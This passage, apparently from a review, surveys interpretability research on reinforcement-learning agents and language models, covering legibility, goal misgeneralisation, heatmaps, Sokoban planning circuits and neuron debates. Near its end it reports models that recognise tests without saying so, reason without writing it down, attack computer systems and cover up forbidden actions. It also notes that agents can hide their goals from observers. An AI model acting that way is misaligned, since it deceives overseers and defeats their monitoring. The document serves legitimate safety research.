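P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before seeing the robot move. P(ξ_S→Q | G) is the probability that a robot heading for G would begin this way. The motion is more legible if the true goal clearly becomes the most likely one earlier.

The two properties conflict when a robot reaches for one of two objects that are close together. Suppose its hand starts at (0, 0), with a green object at (1, 10) and a red one at (−1, 10). The robot wants the green object, the observer initially thinks both are equally likely, and the cost is the distance travelled. The hand could go straight there, or it could swing out to the right through (3, 5). To keep the calculation short, assume the observer considers only the shortest way to finish each movement:

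| Path to the green object | Length | Predictability, relative to the straight path | Probability of green when the hand is halfway up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.05 | 1 | 55% |
| Through (3, 5) | 11.22 | 0.31 | 73% |

Someone who knew the goal would expect the straight path, but an observer who doesn't know it can infer almost nothing by the halfway point. The curved path is less expected but lets the observer identify the goal sooner, because a robot heading for the red object would have little reason to go so far right.

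A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. In user studies, Dragan and Srinivasa found that motion beyond a certain level of unpredictability confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. They therefore limit the robot's search for legible motion to reasonably predictable paths. The robot also has to estimate the cost function that a particular observer has in mind, which they consider a key challenge.

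### Explicability, and two meanings of "predictable"

Other researchers have used these terms in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, tried to sort them out by asking what the observer knows and what remains uncertain:

| Property | What the observer knows | What the behaviour makes clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A set of possible goals | Which goal the agent is pursuing |
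| Explicability | The goal | Whether this is a way they would expect the agent to pursue it |
| Predictability | The goal and any actions so far | What the agent will do next |

Explicability is close to what Dragan and Srinivasa call predictability. For Chakraborti and colleagues, behaviour is predictable if few ways of completing it remain.

Behaviour can be explicable without being predictable. Suppose an agent on a grid has to move two squares right and two squares up. There are six shortest routes, and all of them are explicable because an observer would accept any of them as sensible. But before the agent moves, the observer has a 1/6 chance of guessing the route. After one move to the right, three routes remain, so the chance rises to 1/3. After two moves to the right, the agent can only go up, so the chance is 1. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*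 (2020) expresses predictability as the probability of the remaining behaviour given what the observer has seen and believes about the agent.

Behaviour can also be predictable without being explicable. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, a robot takes a long route because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm may be able to tell where the robot will go next and still find the route strange. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks, but will still need legible and predictable behaviour to coordinate with it.

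An agent can use the same model of its observer to hide its intentions. Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility, and hiding a plan as the inverse of predictability. A designer who wants a highly legible agent therefore has to build that in.

### Legible networks and illegible rules

None of these definitions refers to what is inside the agent, so an opaque network can behave legibly. Persiani and Hellström, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, show how to adjust a trained agent for this without retraining it. They call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. The agent chooses actions using an adjusted Q-value:

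Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

P(π | s, a) is the probability an observer would assign to the agent's real policy π after seeing action a in state s, and α sets how much legibility matters.

Suppose an agent is heading for goal A, but the observer thinks goals A and B are equally likely. Moving up has a Q-value of 10 and moving right has 9.8. The observer expects an agent heading for A to choose each move half the time, and one heading for B to move up 90% of the time and right 10%. The observer's probability for A would fall from 50% to 36% if the agent moved up and rise to 83% if it moved right. With α = 1, the adjusted values are about 8.97 for up and 9.62 for right, so the agent moves right. With α = 0.1, it still moves up.

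In a seven-by-seven grid with three possible goals, Persiani and Hellström's adjusted agents approached their goals along walls that made the destination clear. The researchers also applied the method to a deep Q-network that moves through tunnels and collects cells of one colour. The adjustment discourages actions that would suggest the agent was seeking another colour, but it doesn't make the network's weights easier to read.

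A policy that is easy to read can also produce behavior that is hard to interpret. Under the nine-number rule, the car climbs the left-hand hill before it heads for the flag. Someone watching this climb without knowing where the flag is might reasonably conclude that it is on the left.

Persiani and Hellström argue that the interpretability machine learning researchers usually study helps an expert who inspects an agent afterwards, but not someone who has to work with it in real time. Conversely, a robot with legible movements helps the person beside it, but an investigator would learn little from those movements about why it chose the wrong object.

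### The coin or the end of the level

Legibility assumes that different goals lead to different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for which this was true only after they changed its environment. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to go right.

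The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct throughout, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin rather than simply going right, since both goals fitted the training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates the value of each state during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore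 learned to favour different things, which makes it doubtful that "the agent's goal" always refers to one thing.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

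More varied training can prevent such mistakes, but the amount of variety needed seems to differ from case to case. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

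### What observers can infer from behaviour

Watching more training levels wouldn't have revealed which goal the agent had learned. By Bayes' rule, if two goals make the same behaviour equally likely, seeing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities. Someone who began with even odds between "get the coin" and "go right" would still have even odds after watching a million training levels.

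Changed levels help, but some results are much more informative than others. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent can run into coins by accident, so the first figure is weak evidence of even partial success. If an agent that ignores the coin gets it 55.5% of the time and one that pursues it gets it 95% of the time, then getting the coin once raises the odds that an agent is pursuing it by a factor of only 1.7, while missing it once lowers those odds by a factor of about 9. The most useful levels are therefore those where the coin is easy to reach but out of the way.

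Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, has a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues describe two forms of it. Some reward functions lead to the same actions in every situation, such as one that gives −1 per step in MountainCar and one that gives −2. An observer can never tell these apart from behaviour, but doesn't need to in order to predict the agent. Others lead to different actions only in situations that the observer hasn't seen, as in CoinRun, and these can cause serious surprises.

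A definition of interpretability based on watching behaviour therefore has to specify which situations and goals the observer considers. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent could do well on all three measures. An observer choosing between "wants the coin" and "wants to fight enemies" would quickly and confidently pick the coin. The agent would also seem explicable and predictable, since both are judged against an assumed goal. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that behaviour can meet an observer's expectations even when the observer is wrong about the goal.

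The same problem affects Gyevnar and Towers's test, in which people pick an agent's goal from a list. If every skeleton that people see is attacking the villager, a soldier that protects the villager may look identical to one that only kills skeletons. The answer key could also be wrong, because it gives the goal that each agent's reward function was meant to teach, which the agent may not have learned. A participant who realised that the CoinRun agent had only learned to go right would be marked wrong. Researchers who use this test should first check each agent in changed situations.

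### Testing whether behaviour has a goal

Observers can also see a goal where there is none. Someone who first saw Langton's ant while it was building its highway might think it was heading somewhere, although its rule includes no destination. When an agent fails in a new environment, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or be unable to act effectively there.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ:

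p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first, p_agent, is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed policy d with no goal, averaged over possible policies. The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or policy was beforehand. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward but p_agent is larger on average than the second probability.

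A test of the method used a small grid world where the possible goals were the squares the agent could reach. One agent went to where the goal had been during training, even though the goal had moved. The method gave a 99.99% probability that this agent was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the method gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Both agents failed the task, but only the first failed because it was heading for the wrong square.

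The method is hard to use on larger tasks because the calculation quickly becomes impractical and someone has to decide which goals to include and how plausible each one is. It also can't distinguish between two goals that make the observed behaviour equally likely.

To tell which of two goals an agent is pursuing, researchers need a situation in which the goals lead to different actions, and they can construct one only if they have thought of both goals. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable because they already suspected that the agent might be heading for it. In Pong, researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from a readable decision tree. With a large network, they may have to look for such clues in its internal features, as others have done with an agent that plays CoinRun.

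## Explaining the trained network itself

When no readable policy can do an agent's job, people have to explain the network that does it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by examining the network's internals. Researchers can read every weight and record the activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce for a given input, but it is hard to tell whether their description of the network is right.

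### Predicting what happens when something changes

The way researchers test such descriptions implies a definition of understanding. Under this definition, they understand a network, or part of one, when they can use their description of its internals to predict what changing those internals will do.

The small MountainCar network has two layers of 64 units. Suppose a researcher sees that one unit is active whenever the car rolls left, and concludes that this unit controls when the car pushes left. The unit might track the car's direction perfectly and still have no influence, because later layers might not use its output. If the researcher is right, setting the unit to zero should stop the car from pushing left when it rolls left, and forcing the unit on should make the car push left while it rolls right. If neither happens, the conclusion is wrong.

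Almost any damage makes a network play worse, so a lower score after removing a part is weak evidence about what that part does. *Prism* encountered this problem with its Go agent, which won far fewer games without the moves it normally made under one concept, though the test couldn't show what the concept meant. A prediction of which behaviour will change, how it will change and what will stay the same provides stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to be right by luck.

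A surrogate such as a decision tree can't meet this standard, even if it copies every action, because it has no counterpart to the network's units. The standard also doesn't require that people can understand the account, which could predict every change correctly and still be far too long for anyone to learn.

### What heatmaps leave untested

Heatmaps also involve changing the network's input. One common method is to blur a small patch of the game screen, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the screen. The patches with the largest effects appear brightest. The heatmap shows how sensitive the output is to changes in the pixels, but people usually use it to draw conclusions about the game, such as that the agent is avoiding an enemy.

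In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers use these maps. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 relied on heatmaps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

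Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game, using versions of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball destroy bricks from behind. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and heatmaps light up around them. If that were why the heatmaps light up, they should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the highlighting around the tunnel became fainter in one direction and brighter in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

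The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which heatmaps often highlight the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The heatmaps hardly changed, but the agent's reward fell by different amounts, often because the agent died early. Across these versions, the correlation between the change in heatmap brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. A heatmap can therefore look normal when the agent is not behaving normally.

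The third explanation was that Amidar agents focus on nearby enemies, since those enemies seemed brighter to people who watched the maps. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its brightness, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect.

The Breakout result doesn't quite prove that the agent ignores tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and measured the heatmap, but they didn't measure where the agent then sent the ball, so it might have aimed at tunnels without the heatmap showing it. Either way, the heatmap can't support the popular explanation. They recommend using heatmaps to come up with hypotheses, which researchers then have to test another way. With the Pong agents, for example, researchers had to hide the opponent to expose a weakness that the heatmaps had not revealed.

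### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

A 2020 study of CoinRun used heatmaps in this more modest role and then tested the hypotheses by editing the network. The agent was a convolutional network that saw one 64-by-64 image at a time and had no memory. After about two billion training steps, it failed around 1 level in 200. Its only reward was for reaching the coin, so its value function roughly estimated its chance of finishing the level.

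The researchers focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They used a standard statistical method to combine the layer's many channels into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen where each feature was strongest. Many features matched objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate.

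This revealed some odd mistakes. In one, the agent's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the agent had misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

To check their labels, the researchers changed the weights by hand so that the network would stop noticing buzzsaws. In a separate copy they did the same for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

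| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels and few others. The small rise in the last row for enemies moving right also makes sense, because enemies can turn around.

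But the account was incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised the failure rate by only about two fifths as much. The edits also concern what the agent sees, not what it is trying to do. Langosco's CoinRun agent, for example, still handled obstacles well when it ignored a coin that had been moved.

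### Does varied training make networks readable?

The same researchers found readable features only when the agent had trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features for a kind of thing, such as objects, if its training varies that kind of thing enough, and doesn't otherwise. They reasoned that a network trained on few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general buzzsaw detector. One network trained on just 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and the features it used for this picked out irrelevant background objects.

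They tested the idea by training two networks on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were readable. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

More varied training changes a network's weights but not how many there are, so measuring interpretability by parameter count would give all of these networks the same score.

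The ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment with edited weights. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

### Reading the plans of a Sokoban agent

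Detecting objects is only part of what an agent does. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Good play seems to require planning. A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network learns to play well from reward alone, without being given a model of the game to look ahead with. It also solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move. The network might be planning, or it might be following good rules of thumb.

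*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

The network's memory made these easier to check. It is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off a given square, if it ever would. For each of the five possible answers k, a probe calculates

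score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for that square and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The answer with the highest score wins. A second set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto each square.

A probe might compute the route directly from the board, in which case its success would not be evidence about the network. The researchers therefore trained other probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each level. The probes' predictions improved during the wait, as expected if the agent was refining a plan.

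The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent seemed to try a direct route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence because the researchers picked them out.

The third condition called for interventions. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's own weights w_k to the network's memory, using the weights for "never" on squares along the short route and those for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. As a control, they did the same with random weights of a similar size:

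| Route the researchers tried to change | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, so disturbing the network can be enough to push the agent off its usual route. The probes' weights worked much better in every case, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes detect.

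### How the agent builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a similar network. They inspected each of its 96 memory channels (32 per layer) and found that they could read the plan without probes. They classified 59 of them as "path channels", in which a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move off that square in the channel's direction.

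Repeatedly erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to compare groups of equal size, still reduced it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then set channels directly to change the agent's next action. For the agent's own movement, this worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using a probe. For boxes the gap was small, 86.3% against 82.5%. They explain that the probes had put some weight on channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well without identifying what causes it.

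The weights between the channels showed how the network constructs a route:

1. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

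This account predicts more than the effects of damage. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its routes faded on larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights from step 2 by 1.4 to keep long routes stable, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. According to the account, the agent prefers short routes because their two ends tend to meet sooner, not because it compares lengths to avoid the training penalty of 0.1 points per step. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

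Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network, and they found no meaning for 21 of its 96 channels. They studied one network in detail, though the main mechanisms also appeared in four others. Sokoban suits this kind of work unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and any player would recognise the concepts.

Stronger agents may use concepts that no person has. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim, who tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. The grandmasters studied puzzles instead of verbal explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's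 moves, though it is hard to judge how completely. Unlike experiments that change the network, this one tests whether a person has gained knowledge from it.

### Sparse features and small circuits

A large language model has too many units for anyone to inspect one at a time, as the Sokoban researchers did with 96 channels, so researchers look for simpler descriptions. Simplicity is again a goal, but for the explanation rather than the agent.

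A trained network would be easier to explain if each neuron stood for one thing. Anthropic (2022) reported that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to undo the mixing. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Training minimises

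‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the features fᵢ are never negative. The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty for using many features or strong ones. λ sets how much error is acceptable for a simpler description, much like the constant C in Rudin's formula.

The simplest description of a network can be false. Suppose a CoinRun network represents "enemy" and "moving left" separately, in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Suppose also that in the data every enemy moves left and nothing else does. An autoencoder could use two features, for a penalty of 2λ, or a single "enemy moving left" feature that points halfway between the two directions and has a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the single feature for its lower penalty. But anyone who relied on that feature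 would wrongly predict what happens when someone removes "moving left" and keeps "enemy".

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual summary scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found something the network learned. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University adds that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple methods on the AxBench benchmark, and that training them relies more on intuition than on systematic method.

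A circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that produces one behaviour, can be small because the behaviour is simple or because the researchers explained very little of what the model does. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that published circuits in language models tend to be simpler than their own account of the Sokoban network, although language models are more complex than that network. Some of the most detailed language-model circuits hold only for a particular prompt.

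### When a short description leaves something out

One way to balance brevity and accuracy is to add the bits in a description to the bits needed to list its exceptions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. Suppose such a neuron fires on 100 out of 10,000 passages, 90 about Colorado and 10 about tornadoes. The description "Colorado" leaves ten exceptions. Picking out one passage among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so listing all ten takes about 130. Adding " or tornado" to the description takes 11 characters, or 88 bits at 8 bits each, so the longer description is better.

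When there are only five exceptions, listing them takes about 65 bits, and the best description no longer mentions tornadoes. This is reasonable for summarising the neuron, but it would be a bad way to find the one unusual situation in which an agent does something dangerous. Similarly, a 95% accurate description of the corridor agent can leave out its only jump.

### The dispute over readable neurons

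*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles." In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

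Cammarata thinks most neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things began with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. On this view, a neuron's history explains what it groups together, whereas under superposition the grouping would be nearly arbitrary.

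The best evidence in the essay comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After Cammarata retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things instead.

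The 90% figure is less certain. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. Judging whether two jobs are related after seeing both is also risky, because people can find a connection between almost any two things. A famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both. That explanation could be true or just convenient. One could test it by showing the network V shapes on other objects to see whether the neuron fires, then removing the neuron to see whether the network gets worse at recognising such shapes.

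The objections appear in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

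The 90% figure and the figure below 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Someone can know what every word in a legal contract means without understanding what the contract commits them to. Cammarata's evidence is about what Lipton calls decomposability, where each part of a model has a meaning. Hilton seems to want something closer to an explanation of how the parts produce the model's behaviour, which labels alone don't provide.

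Later measurements show how much such an explanation would have to cover. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one model and set the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons then in use raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it needed rose about twentyfold, which makes the larger models look much harder to follow.

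Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons picked partly by their descriptions, using them to detect harmful text and to change what a model wrote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results give Cammarata's claim some support, because the chosen neurons had roughly the effects people expected. They don't show that the descriptions are complete, since a neuron can be useful for detecting harmful text and also do other things.

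### Usefulness as the test

Shone and Dunlap asked whether neurons help with safety work, and some of the largest interpretability teams now judge all their research by whether it helps with that work. Their reasons mostly concern language-model agents, which write software, use tools and carry out long tasks. Such an agent chooses its next piece of text or command based on the text it has seen so far. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, but it is vastly larger than a Sokoban network and has no board on which its plans could be laid out.

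*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly. Nanda had already become pessimistic about ambitious reverse-engineering. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reported, in his introduction to an interview, that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

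The team judges its progress with proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for the real ones. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda's first example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so detecting that recognition is useful even if most of the model remains unexplained.

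A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to explain the network itself is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to supervise them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a similar trend in its own models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written output may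 not show this.

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders for this kind of work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn activations into text, and another to turn the text back into activations. The better the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more reward the pair receives. The method resembles Bashir's test, in which one model describes a program and another rebuilds it.

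Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers had to check these cases with independent methods because nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or readable. A description only has to contain what the second model needs to rebuild the activations.

### A tool that works may explain nothing

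Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will push out the search for understanding. An online essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods now have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model, so projects survive if they win on the chosen measure, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The essay gives the example of natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description can include thoughts that never occurred in the model being studied.

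Another objection is that it is hard to know in advance which knowledge will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them.

The DeepMind team's approach partly answers this, because it leaves room for research that starts from curiosity. Nanda and colleagues say that such work can be very effective but can also lose direction, so they advise setting a time limit and then checking the results with a proxy task. The check is useful because the people who inferred tunnel-seeking from heatmaps also thought they understood their agents. Someone who claims to know how a network works should be able to use that knowledge, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they got their agent to solve a much larger board. Lindsey's team continues to do basic research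 on how models think and generalise.

But a method can pass a practical test without explaining the network. The Sokoban probes for the agent's movement could predict where it was going, which would be enough for someone who only wanted a warning before a bad move. Attempts to redirect the agent with similar probes succeeded only about a fifth of the time, because the probes had partly picked up on the wrong channels. A warning system built on them might also fail without anyone noticing if further training changed how those channels relate to the plan, and only someone who knew how the agent makes its plans would know to check.
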